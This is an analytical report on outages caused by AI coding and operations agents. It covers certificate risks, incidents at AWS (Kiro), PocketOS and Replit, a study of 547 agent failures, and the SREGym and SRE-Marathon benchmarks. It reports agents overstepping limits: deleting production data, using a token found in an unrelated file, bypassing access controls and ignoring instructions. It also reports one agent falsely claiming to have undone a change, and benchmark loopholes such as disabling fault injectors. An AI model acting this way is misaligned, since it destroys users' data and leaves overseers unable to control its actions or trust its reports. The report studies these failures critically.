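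| Certificate | Who can revoke it | What can stop working | What recovery requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf of a public website | The owner, by asking the CA, or the CA itself | That website, for software that checks | A new certificate on every machine that served the old one |
| Intermediate of a public CA | The CA that signed it | Every website with a leaf below it, possibly at thousands of companies | New leaves from another intermediate, installed by each owner |
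| Leaf of an internal service | The company | Connections between that service and others that check | A new certificate for that service |
| Intermediate of a private CA | The company | Connections between all services that rely on it | A new intermediate, and new leaves for all of those services |

The shop's agent can't revoke a public CA's intermediate certificate, because the shop doesn't own it. But it might well be able to revoke the shop's private intermediate certificate if somebody gave it broad permissions over certificates.

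The Forum's rules cover only certificates for servers that people reach over the internet, so a company can set its own rules for a private CA. It could allow suspension, or issue certificates that last a few hours and not use revocation. It also controls the software at both ends of each connection, which should speed up recovery. But a program that rejects a certificate just fails, whereas a customer can sometimes click past a browser's warning. Recovery may also stall if the system that distributes new certificates uses one from the revoked intermediate, because it can't connect to the services that need them. An agent can't connect to those services either if its tool server uses a certificate from that intermediate.

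### Shorter lifetimes

Public certificates are getting shorter lives, so their owners have to replace them more often. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum's members adopted a schedule that cuts the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. According to the Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 issuers voted for it, none voted against and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted for it.

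| Date of issue | Longest lifetime | How long a CA may reuse its check that the applicant controls the name | Fewest certificates needed to cover a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 1 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 2 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 4 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 8 |

Some issuers shorten certificate lifetimes a little earlier. DigiCert has limited its certificates to 199 days since 24 February 2026 and will lower the limit to 99 days on 1 March 2027.

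Supporters of the change start from the weakness of revocation services, which the ballot describes as slow, unreliable and hard to scale. Software enforces expiry dates very reliably, so a stolen key or an outdated certificate does less harm if the certificate expires soon. More frequent renewal should also push owners to automate. The 24-hour revocation rule has always implied that owners could replace a certificate within a day, but the ballot acknowledges that many weren't prepared to. Forgotten renewals still seem to happen even at large companies. When Microsoft 365 had an outage on 31 August 2026, Born's Tech and Windows World, in *EX1464935* (2026), inferred from the error messages that a certificate had expired. Microsoft confirmed the outage, but not necessarily that cause.

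The objection to shorter certificate lifetimes is that automated renewal gets more chances to fail. A company with 50 public certificates needs at least 100 new ones a year under the current limit and will need about 400 from March 2029. To have no more failures than today, it would have to cut its failure rate per renewal to a quarter of the current rate. Automation can also fail when certificates are revoked. Else (2026), who runs several websites, had connection problems for days after an issuer revoked some of their certificates, because the web server failed to replace all of them automatically. This is one person's experience, and Else didn't know why the server failed. A renewal program that checks only expiry dates would not respond to a revocation.

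If a brief network fault interrupts the renewal of a 47-day certificate after 30 days, the program has 17 days left to try again. Retrying doesn't help if an agent tidying up the shop's DNS has deleted a record that the CA reads to check control of the name. Every attempt that needs this check then fails, and customers notice nothing until the certificate expires. Today the CA can rely on an earlier check for up to 200 days, so the deletion might go unnoticed for months. With the ten-day limit, the next renewal would expose it within weeks, when the agent's change is easier to trace.

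On balance, the case for shorter lifetimes looks stronger, provided somebody monitors the result. 12happy, which sells such monitoring, recommends checking from outside the network which certificate each name actually serves, rather than relying on the renewal log. The advice is sound, and it also applies when an agent reports a successful renewal.

### Have AI agents caused such outages?

We found no public case of an AI agent causing a DNS or certificate outage, but we ran only three news searches: one on AI agents deleting DNS records, one on DNS misconfiguration and AI, and one on expired certificates in 2026. None of them combined agents with certificates, and we didn't search research papers or incident databases. Companies also don't always publish the causes of their outages.

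People now commonly suspect AI when systems fail. After failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in November 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he believed AI was responsible, citing a contact he wouldn't name. *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Chase each blamed a software bug, while the FAA blamed a flood of data on its telecommunications network. Microsoft expressly ruled out AI agents, and none of the three organisations mentioned DNS or certificates. The AI critic Gary Marcus doubted that the explanations were complete.

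## What outages have agents caused so far?

The companies involved in two earlier incidents agree that someone was using an AI agent, unlike those involved in the failures of November 2026. The first incident, in December 2025, interrupted a cost-reporting service at AWS while an engineer was using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In the second, in April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use to run their business. Both agents were tools for writing software and weren't sold as operations agents, but they had access to live systems.

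In one well-known case from July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit ran unauthorised commands and deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change production (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026, *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*). The cases described here date from July 2025 to May 2026, and there may well be later ones.

### Kiro and the deleted environment

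The public learned of the Kiro outage two months after it happened. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, a Financial Times article (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), cited four people familiar with the matter who said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The system customers use to explore their AWS costs was then disrupted for 13 hours.

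An environment here is usually one complete installation of a system, with its running programs, settings and network. Deleting and rebuilding a test environment is an ordinary way to clear a persistent fault, but doing so in production leaves users without the service until the rebuild is finished. Neither the newspaper nor Amazon has explained what fault Kiro was supposed to fix or why recovery took so long.

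Amazon replied in comments to the newspaper, in a blog post, and in a statement that appears in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

| Point | The newspaper's account | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Service affected | A system for exploring AWS costs | AWS Cost Explorer, in one of two regions in mainland China |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
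| What Kiro did | Chose to delete and recreate the environment | No comment on this point |
| Permissions | AI tools had the same permissions as the engineer using them | The engineer had broader permissions than expected |
| Approval | No second person had to approve the change | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
| Cause | Errors involving AI tools | User error, which could have happened with any tool or by hand |

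Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's can mostly both be true. Amazon's concerns the engineer's excessive permissions, and AWS's systems could have blocked the deletion if the role had been narrower. The newspaper's concerns Kiro's choice of repair, since those permissions would have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a less destructive one. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment.

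Amazon is surely right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. An experienced engineer might have hesitated to tear down a production system that customers were using, or might have done the same thing under pressure. It's hard to judge how unreasonable the plan was without knowing the original fault.

Approval is the more important gap. If Kiro asks for authorisation by default, either somebody had changed that setting or somebody approved the deletion. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody looked at the individual steps. "User error" is a fair description if an engineer read the plan and approved it. But if the agent ran unattended, the user's error was trusting it with production, and Amazon's account is much closer to the newspaper's than its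 tone suggests.

After the outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that the outage was simple user error. But a second reviewer can catch a bad command from a person or an agent, so the new requirement is consistent with either explanation. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, with or without AI.

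Amazon and some of its employees gave conflicting accounts of a second incident. Several employees told the Financial Times that an AI tool had been at the centre of an earlier disruption, and three of them named Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon told the newspaper that both incidents were user error and that the second did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Its blog post then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

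So Amazon accepts that a second event occurred but disputes where. The senior AWS employee, however, said "we've already seen at least two production outages". No public account describes what Amazon Q did, how long the disruption lasted or whom it affected, so the incident adds very little evidence.

Even the December outage was small. It affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending and doesn't run any of their systems, and Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption. Conventional automation caused the DynamoDB outage two months earlier, which did far more damage.

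### PocketOS and the borrowed token

PocketOS rented its servers and storage from Railway, a hosting company. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the deletion a day later in a public post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to the post, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

On 24 April 2026, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it found a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage that Railway attaches to a service. The deletion required an API token, a credential for sending commands to Railway. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task.

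PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Railway accepted the token for every operation, including deleting volumes, and Crane says nobody at PocketOS knew this. The agent sent one request to delete the volume that held the production database, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups.

When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. The post calls this a confession, but a language model composes such an explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what led to the call. The explanation does fit the facts, and if it's accurate, the case is a real example of the confusion between staging and production that He and Yu could illustrate only with invented scenarios.

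The agent also had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice to the model, and that the platform receiving the command has to enforce the limits. Railway did not enforce any here, because the token was valid and its API required nothing more.

#### How long was PocketOS down?

In Crane's post, "30+ hours" is the time that had passed since the deletion without Railway being able to say whether it could recover the data. Many accounts give it as the length of the outage, as does the AI-generated summary in an international register of AI incidents, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). But by then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers were working again with large gaps in their records. Crane doesn't say when the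 software came back.

Much of the harm came from the missing data. On Saturday morning, rental office staff had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system was still charging them.

Railway eventually recovered the data. In the company's public account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS is back "with all their data". Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters such as the loss of a data centre, whether or not a customer has set up backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Crane had good reason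 to believe they were gone, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

#### What Railway changed

Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions through the API were immediate and irreversible. Railway has now extended the 48-hour window to the API and also delays deleting backups. An agent could presumably still take a database offline with one call, but the owner could restore it without waiting days for an answer.

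Crane and Railway disagree about how far customers can restrict a token. Crane writes that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful and that customers can't restrict one by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that customers can choose a token for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and can limit a project token to a single environment. The PocketOS token had account-wide access. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave the token more access than the work required.

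Railway's list seems to show that Crane is wrong about environments, but as Abdelwahab describes them, all three kinds of token limit where a token works rather than what it can do there. If the domains belonged to the production site, PocketOS would have needed a production token, which could still have deleted the production volume. Crane is right to ask for a token that can only manage domains, because it would have stopped the agent from deleting the volume. Railway does offer finer permissions to outside applications that customers connect to their accounts, but the post doesn't announce them for ordinary tokens.

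Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer had made much the same mistake through the same API. *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum, describes a database that wouldn't start because it had two volumes attached in the same place. The customer tried to resolve the conflict by deleting one, but deleted the one with the production data. The post doesn't mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only in the dashboard.

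In Railway's case, this supports Amazon's argument about Kiro that a dangerous interface is dangerous whoever uses it. It also shows that Railway's staff knew about the missing safeguard before an agent ran into the problem. The customer in the forum post was deliberately repairing a production database and chose the wrong volume, whereas the PocketOS agent was working in staging and reached production only because it searched for a credential that nobody had given it for the task.

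*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Claude Code erased a live course website after its owner had let the agent make and carry out the changes from start to finish. An agent can therefore cause this kind of damage without finding a credential in an unrelated file.

### Outages in which a person made the change

The PocketOS agent changed live systems itself, and so did Kiro, according to the newspaper. AI can also contribute to an outage when an engineer deploys code that a model wrote or follows a model's bad advice. Reports about Amazon's problems in March 2026 often confuse these cases with ones where an agent made the change itself.

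Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours that month, and customers couldn't pay, see prices or open their accounts. It was one of four severe incidents within a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that a briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg, citing the newspaper, which saw both versions of the note, writes that the reference to AI was removed before the meeting.

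Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the wider damage to its own systems, which let one engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have.

According to internal Amazon documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarised, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout on 2 March, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon Q was one of the triggers, so this is probably the incident that Amazon describes. According to the same documents, the company lost 6.3 million orders on 5 March after somebody deployed a change to production without the formal documentation and approval process. If Amazon's account is right, AI had no part in this larger incident.

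Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to have two people review their work before changing code, record the change in an internal approval tool and use a system that automatically applies the company's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that this would add "controlled friction" to the most important parts of the shop.

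The Financial Times, citing the briefing note, reported that Amazon would also require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. That denial is compatible with the two-reviewer rule, which NDTV describes as covering code changes in general, but it contradicts the reported rule for AI-assisted changes unless Amazon planned that rule and then dropped it.

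Rules of this kind apply when somebody changes code and sends it through the normal deployment process. They would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because the agent sent a command straight to the hosting company without proposing a code change that anybody could have reviewed. The peer review that AWS introduced after the Kiro outage comes closer to addressing such a case, since it applies to access to production rather than to code.

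The outdated wiki matters for operations agents too, because they rely on the same kind of manual. In the March incident, an engineer had the chance to stop the bad advice from reaching the live system but followed it anyway. Having a person approve each step therefore doesn't guarantee that bad advice will be caught if that person knows no more than the agent.

### What 547 complaints about coding tools add

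Individual cases can't show whether such behaviour is rare. For a larger sample, Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 issues, which are problem reports posted by users, from the public GitHub pages of 13 AI coding models and tools, including Claude Code. They left out six agent frameworks because their issues were mostly about interface bugs and local setup problems.

Three language models then judged each issue, and 789 remained. Three people read these and removed setup mistakes, feature requests phrased as safety concerns, and ordinary bugs with no operational effect. That left 547 failures, or 3.3% of the original issues. To check that the readers applied the categories consistently, the researchers compared two trained annotators' labels with the first author's on samples of 30 and 39 issues. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect.

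All of these failures occurred in normal use, without an attacker. The researchers rated 326 of the 547 as high or critical in severity. They found that 411 incidents degraded a system to some extent, 170 caused data loss and 101 caused a security breach, with some incidents counted in more than one group. The agent violated an explicit instruction in 221 cases, irreversibly destroyed something in 134 and bypassed an access control in 100. Over 65% of the incidents arose while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems, tasks similar to those of operations agents.

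In one reported production outage, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service and told it to add new code without modifying anything that already existed. The agent changed the configuration file anyway, and the service failed to start. It then told the developer that it had undone the change, but it hadn't. The agent also added a software library that didn't work on the hosting platform, and production crashed and stayed down until the developer rolled everything back.

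But most of the 411 cases of "system degradation" can't simply be counted as outages, because the category also covers damage to a developer's own machine or project that no customer would notice. The severity scale is just as broad. Its examples of critical harm include the deletion of 3,000 lines of working code and $2,400 in wasted cloud fees. In the second example, an agent set up an expensive database for a small set of development data. No service went down, and the developer noticed six months later, when the bill arrived.

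The 3.3% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often an agent fails per task. People rarely file an issue when everything goes well, and many who have trouble probably never file one either. Tools with busy public pages get more reports regardless of how safe they are. The total also excludes any real failures that the three language models wrongly discarded.

The reports also come from the people who suffered the damage and often leave out the exact prompt, so an outsider can't check what the agent was asked to do. The researchers could confirm that a report described a real kind of failure, but a user can be mistaken about the cause. In May 2026, for example, a customer complained on Railway's forum that the company's own AI agent had replaced a database volume with an empty one (siriuswitje, 2026, *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*). A week later, Railway's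 staff replied that the data was still on the volume. An outage of Railway's platform had corrupted the database's log of recent changes, which kept the database from starting. The agent may have attached an empty volume during the attempted repairs, but it hadn't lost the data.

Self-reports are most useful for showing that a type of failure exists. A hundred reports of agents getting around access controls make it harder to dismiss the PocketOS agent's search for a token as a one-off. Since 221 users reported that an agent had ignored an explicit instruction, it would be unwise to rely on a written rule alone to protect a production database.

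### Why there is no outage rate

Calculating how often agents cause outages requires the number of outages and the number of changes that agents made. The companies in these cases have published neither. Amazon, which sells AI tools, told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them, but it gave no figures.

Incident registers don't fill the gap, because they mostly collect what others have published. The AI Incident Database's page on Kiro, *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), reproduces a personal blog post. The post states as fact that Kiro deleted the environment "without asking for permission first", which Amazon hasn't confirmed and the newspaper's sources only imply. It also lists stages of an investigation that appear in neither Amazon's account nor the newspaper's. Counting entries in such registers would therefore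 mean counting press coverage, including some of its errors.

Comparing agents with human operators would be harder still. People also delete the wrong database, as in the earlier case at Railway, and nobody keeps a public count of those outages either. Even with both counts, a fair comparison would require similar tasks. If engineers give agents mainly routine work, agents could cause fewer outages per change than people and still be worse at the same job. If engineers instead give agents the faults they couldn't fix themselves, the comparison would make agents look worse than they are.

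No one knows how many agent-caused outages companies have kept to themselves. AWS wrote an internal report on the Kiro outage, and the public heard of it only because employees talked to a newspaper. Crane went public while PocketOS was waiting for an answer from Railway, and asked reporters to get in touch. A company that quietly gets its data back has little reason to publicize the loss. The known cases are also mostly deletions, which are easy to notice and describe. If an agent extended a ten-minute outage to twenty by restarting a busy service once too often, the company might well record it as an ordinary incident without mentioning the agent.

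## Do agents repair live systems in tests, or make them worse?

Benchmarks avoid the problem of unreported outages because researchers break the systems themselves and record every change an agent makes. The two main benchmarks have produced very different results, and much of the gap comes from how the tests work. In May 2026, Clark and colleagues reported that the best agent on SREGym repaired 78.5% of faults. In September, Tian and colleagues reported that no method on SRE-Marathon repaired more than 2.4%.

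### One fault at a time

SREGym has 90 problems set in test applications, such as a hotel booking site and a social network, that run on Kubernetes under simulated traffic. For each problem, the researchers inject a fault, such as a wrong network port, and give the agent up to 30 minutes. The agent can read measurements, logs and traces of individual requests, and can run any command in Kubernetes' command-line program. It submits a written diagnosis and then attempts a repair without being told whether the diagnosis was right.

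A language model grades the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions, and a pass normally requires seven favourable answers. Its verdict matched a human expert's in 95 of 100 sampled cases. Software checks the repair on the live system. Operations teams usually call any action that ends or reduces a fault's effect on users a *mitigation*, even if the cause remains. SREGym's check is stricter because it requires the injected fault to be gone and the application to be healthy.

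Clark and colleagues tested three agents: Stratus, which is built for operations, and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Each agent tried every problem three times in a quiet system and three times while the researchers caused two brief, harmless faults every five minutes, such as a crash that Kubernetes repairs by itself.

| Agent and model | Right diagnosis, quiet / disturbed | Repaired, quiet / disturbed | Both in the same run, quiet / disturbed |
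|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |

The disturbances made diagnosis worse for every agent but barely changed the repair rate in three of the four rows. The exception was Stratus on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose repair rate fell by 17 points. The researchers found that it often ran out of time. Real systems are rarely free of such disturbances, so the second figure in each cell is probably the better guide to performance in production. By that figure, Claude Code had the highest repair rate.

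The choice of model mattered even more. In a quiet system, Stratus repaired 78.5% of faults when it used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 40.4% when it used Kimi K2.5.

Most of the 90 problems resemble those in older benchmarks, but 13 are new types, including failing hardware and metastable failures. Agents got both the diagnosis and the repair right less often on these. In a quiet system, Claude Code's success rate fell from 60.8% on problems taken from older benchmarks to 28.2% on the new types. Stratus on Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 63.7% to 17.9%, and Codex from 57.8% to 15.4%.

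Claude Code's whole drop came from diagnosis. It repaired 74.4% of the new faults, slightly more than the 71.6% it managed on the older problems, but correctly diagnosed only 38.5% of them. Codex got worse at both diagnosis and repair. Each of these percentages is based on 39 runs, three for each of 13 problems. Claude Code got both diagnosis and repair right in 11 of its 39 runs without disturbances and 19 of 39 with them. The disturbances are unlikely to have helped, so differences of that size may well be due to chance.

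One of the new problems simulates a failing disk that crashes a database with an input/output error. In nine runs on a quiet system, no agent identified the disk as the cause, and Clark and colleagues found no sign that agents considered the standard disk checks. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or the application's error handling. An agent that acted on such a diagnosis in production might restart or reconfigure working software while the disk continued to fail.

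### Repairs that follow a wrong diagnosis

Agents repaired the fault in 68% to 89% of runs after a correct diagnosis, depending on the agent and the disturbances, and in 22% to 62% after a wrong one. About a sixth of Codex's successful repairs in a quiet system followed a wrong diagnosis, as did more than a third of those by Stratus on Kimi K2.5 with disturbances. For Codex, this was 10.4% of all runs, which is the difference between the last two columns of the table.

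Clark and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. An agent may recognise a symptom and apply a remedy that often works, or it may form a new hypothesis when the fault persists and try again. In the second case the agent may well understand the fault by the time it repairs it, but the benchmark grades only the diagnosis it submitted at the start. "Repaired without understanding" is therefore too harsh a description of some of these runs.

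The success rate was 25 to 46 points lower after a wrong diagnosis, which the researchers take as a sign that diagnosis guides repair. That is plausible, but part of the gap must come from the problems themselves, since a fault that is hard to diagnose is often hard to repair too. Giving the agent the right diagnosis probably wouldn't close the whole gap.

In a benchmark, a repair that succeeds on the fourth attempt counts as much as one that succeeds on the first. In production, the three failed attempts would also have changed a system that customers were using, and any of them might have restarted a healthy service. Undoing a failed attempt, as Stratus does, may require another restart.

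A wrong diagnosis can also do harm after the service has recovered. Suppose the agent reports that a lack of memory caused the failure and that it has fixed this, when one of its later changes happened to restore a missing password. The engineers may buy more memory, and whatever removed the password could remove it again. The engineers may also give the agent more freedom because it seems to have solved the incident.

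### Patches, restarts and a loophole in ITBench

On SREGym, agents ran between 5.5 and 14.5 read-only Kubernetes commands for each "write" command, which changes the system. Among write commands, Stratus used patches most often. These edit part of a stored configuration and made up 39% to 41% of its write commands. The command family that restarts deployments made up 8% to 11% of Stratus's write commands, compared with 29% to 40% for the two coding agents.

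These shares overstate how often the coding agents restarted something, because `kubectl rollout` commands can also undo an update or report on its progress. About a third of Codex's write commands started temporary containers or opened connections for testing, which hardly affects the application. A patch to a deployment's template also restarts the service, so Stratus's preference for patches doesn't mean it restarted services less often.

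Restarts can also make a benchmark score misleading. ITBench, an earlier benchmark from IBM, has 18 problems in which agents must repair a fault. According to Clark and colleagues, a program that kept restarting replicas without diagnosing anything could "solve" eight of them (44%), because the restarts cleared the alert but left the defect in place.

The same thing can happen in production. If checkout has a memory leak, a restart frees the memory and the alert stops. A few hours later, memory fills up and the agent restarts it again. An agent that judges success by the alert will record two successful repairs. Sometimes a restart is right while engineers look for the leak, but somebody has to know that the leak is still there. The loophole would matter even more if developers trained agents on such problems, because they would be rewarding restarts.

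SREGym closes this loophole by checking the live system rather than the alert. It also hides the software that creates the faults. In ITBench and another older benchmark, AIOpsLab, agents could find that software in the cluster and switch it off, which isn't a skill an operations team needs.

### Sixty faults in an hour

In SREGym, agents know there is a fault and have half an hour to deal with it. In SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues inject about 60 faults into a running application over 60 minutes, at shrinking intervals, and then watch for another 30 minutes. On average about six faults are active at once, with a peak of 10 or 11. Some are code or configuration changes that pass the usual checks before they reach the live system. Nobody tells the agent when a fault begins, so it has to work this out from alerts.

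The agent has 19 tools. Ten are read-only, one files incident reports, and two prepare code changes without deploying them. The other six change the running system by restarting a service, rolling it back, changing its number of replicas, editing its configuration, switching a feature on or off, or deploying a code fix. The benchmark starts the agent every two minutes and stops it after 110 seconds. The agent keeps its notes between runs in a private workspace.

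Each fault is worth one point, split into three equal parts. The agent gets the first part if it groups at least one of the fault's alerts into a matching incident, the second if it also names the right service and the exact cause, and the third if it then repairs the fault. The final score is the average over all faults, out of 100, and the benchmark halves it if the agent attempts a forbidden operation. An agent gets no credit for naming the right cause in words the benchmark doesn't recognise, so the scores probably understate how much the agents understood.

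Tian and colleagues tested ten methods. Nine used a language model and ran on both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which makes 19 configurations in total. Each configuration ran once on each of three applications. The last two columns show the harm to users as a percentage of the harm in a run where nobody acted.

| Method | How it works | Score, Kimi / Luna | Harm to users, Kimi | Harm to users, Luna |
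|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook | Fixed rules, no language model | 33.5 | 111.0% (no model) | – |
| ReAct | The model chooses every tool call | 25.4 / 16.3 | 86.9% | 100.8% |
| RAG | One model call writes a plan, and software carries it out | 23.5 / 8.2 | 150.5% | 93.5% |
| ORBIT | Keeps a detailed record of open incidents | 25.6 / 25.9 | 92.8% | 98.6% |
| OpenSRE | Open-source operations agent | 3.7 / 8.3 | 99.7% | 92.5% |
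| Keep-agent | Rules group the alerts, and one model call plans repairs | 41.3 / 31.3 | 92.1% | 84.5% |
| Codex | Coding agent | 8.1 / 20.4 | 131.7% | 85.6% |
| Claude Code | Coding agent | 13.4 / 14.3 | 103.1% | 80.7% |
| OpsMem | Diagnosis method with added repair tools | 19.8 / 21.0 | 124.3% | 77.4% |
| COCA | Diagnosis method with added repair tools | 19.6 / 28.0 | 132.3% | 87.6% |

Keep-agent had the best score, 41.3, but nearly all of it came from grouping alerts and naming causes. It was also the only method that took any faults through all three stages, one with Kimi K2.5 and two with GPT-5.6 Luna. Keep-agent groups alerts with simple rules. RAG uses the same kind of model call, prompt and readings, but leaves the grouping to the model. RAG scored only 23.5 with Kimi K2.5, so the rules were much better than the model at deciding which alerts belonged together. Runbook, the script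 without a model, came second overall.

Much of the low repair rate comes from a lack of time. SRE-Marathon removes each fault after four to 12 minutes, so the agent starts only about two to six times while the fault is active. On SREGym, with a single fault to fix, the average repair time ranged from about six minutes for Codex to 22 for Stratus on Kimi K2.5, counting each timeout as 30 minutes. Many of those repairs would have come after SRE-Marathon had removed the fault.

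When Tian and colleagues injected only five faults and left them in place, ReAct with Kimi K2.5 repaired 50% of them. It repaired 18% when there were ten faults and 0.6% in the full test. The short tests also used different schedules and start intervals, so workload may not explain the whole drop. Even with five faults, ReAct completed all three stages for only 17% of them, so most of its repairs came without a correct grouping or diagnosis, as many did on SREGym.

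Besides running out of time, the agents often reached the right service but applied the wrong remedy. With Kimi K2.5, 44 of ReAct's 46 actions targeted a service with an active fault that was never repaired. In two runs, a service received a bad image tag, the label that specifies which version of a program Kubernetes should run, and needed a rollback. Keep-agent rolled the service back three minutes after the fault began, and it recovered. In the other run, Claude Code identified the service but first tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the benchmark's rules rejected. It got to the rollback two minutes before the fault was due to end anyway, which was too late.

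#### What counts as a risky action

SRE-Marathon also has a measure called *intervention risk*. An agent must link most of its actions to an incident it has reported, and an action counts as risky if it reaches beyond the services that the incident can affect. Attempts at forbidden operations, such as reading a protected password, count as well:

intervention risk = (actions out of scope + forbidden attempts) / (actions carried out + forbidden attempts)

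An agent that carries out ten actions, two of them out of scope, and attempts one forbidden operation has a risk of 3/11, or 27%. No agent attempted a forbidden operation under any method, but this is only mildly reassuring because the 19 tools don't include those operations, and the agents had no general shell they could use to do something like the PocketOS deletion.

ReAct had the highest intervention risk, 21.7% with Kimi K2.5 and 34.9% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Keep-agent and RAG had a risk of about 1.5% with Kimi K2.5, but 46% and 47% of their actions in those runs hit no service with an active fault. An action can be within the scope of a reported incident and still be pointless, for instance because the fault has already gone. A low intervention risk therefore means only that an agent stayed near the problem it reported. The service may not have needed the change, and the change may have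 done harm.

### Were users better off when nobody acted?

To compare harm to users, Tian and colleagues estimate how many requests failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds:

D = ∫ min(1, e + ℓ) · q dt

Here e is the share of requests that fail, ℓ is the share that are too slow, and q is the number of requests per second. If the shop's storefront receives 3,000 requests a second for ten minutes and 10% of them fail or are too slow, D is 180,000. The researchers divide this by the value of D from a run with the same faults where nobody acted. If that run had 150,000 degraded requests, the result is 120%, and customers would have been better off without the agent.

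Seven of the 19 configurations are above 100%, and RAG with Kimi K2.5 reaches 150.5%. These results don't show that the seven did worse than doing nothing, because the same table includes a method that did nothing.

ORBIT never carried out an action. With Kimi K2.5 it only read, wrote reports and handed over tasks, and with GPT-5.6 Luna it passed repairs to a helper agent that never submitted one. Its runs were in effect more runs without intervention, so they should have come out at 100%, but they came out at 92.8% and 98.6%. Two runs of the same system with the same faults can therefore differ by seven points even when no one intervenes. These figures are averages over three applications, and a single application probably varies more.

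OpsMem suggests that the variation could be much larger. With Kimi K2.5, its result was 124.3%, although it carried out only five actions in three runs. Those five may have caused the damage, since one badly chosen action can take down a service. But if they didn't, chance alone can produce a difference of 24 points.

ReAct's 100.8% with GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Code's 103.1% with Kimi K2.5 are closer to 100% than ORBIT's 92.8%, so they provide no evidence of harm. Runbook's 111.0% isn't far outside that range. The results for Codex, COCA and RAG with Kimi K2.5 are harder to dismiss. RAG is the most plausible case of real damage, since almost half of its 68 changes were to services with no active fault, but its result with GPT-5.6 Luna was 93.5%.

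The apparent improvements are just as uncertain. OpsMem and Claude Code, both with GPT-5.6 Luna, had the two best results (77.4% and 80.7%) but repaired no faults. An agent can help users without removing a fault, for example by adding replicas, but this is unlikely to have prevented a fifth of the harm.

The design has two likely sources of such variation. The researchers recorded only one run without intervention for each application, so if that run happened to go badly, every method looks better than it was. The schedule of faults also advances each time the agent starts, rather than by the clock. Some faults take minutes to deploy, so faults can stay active longer in a slow run, which could add degraded requests whatever the agent does.

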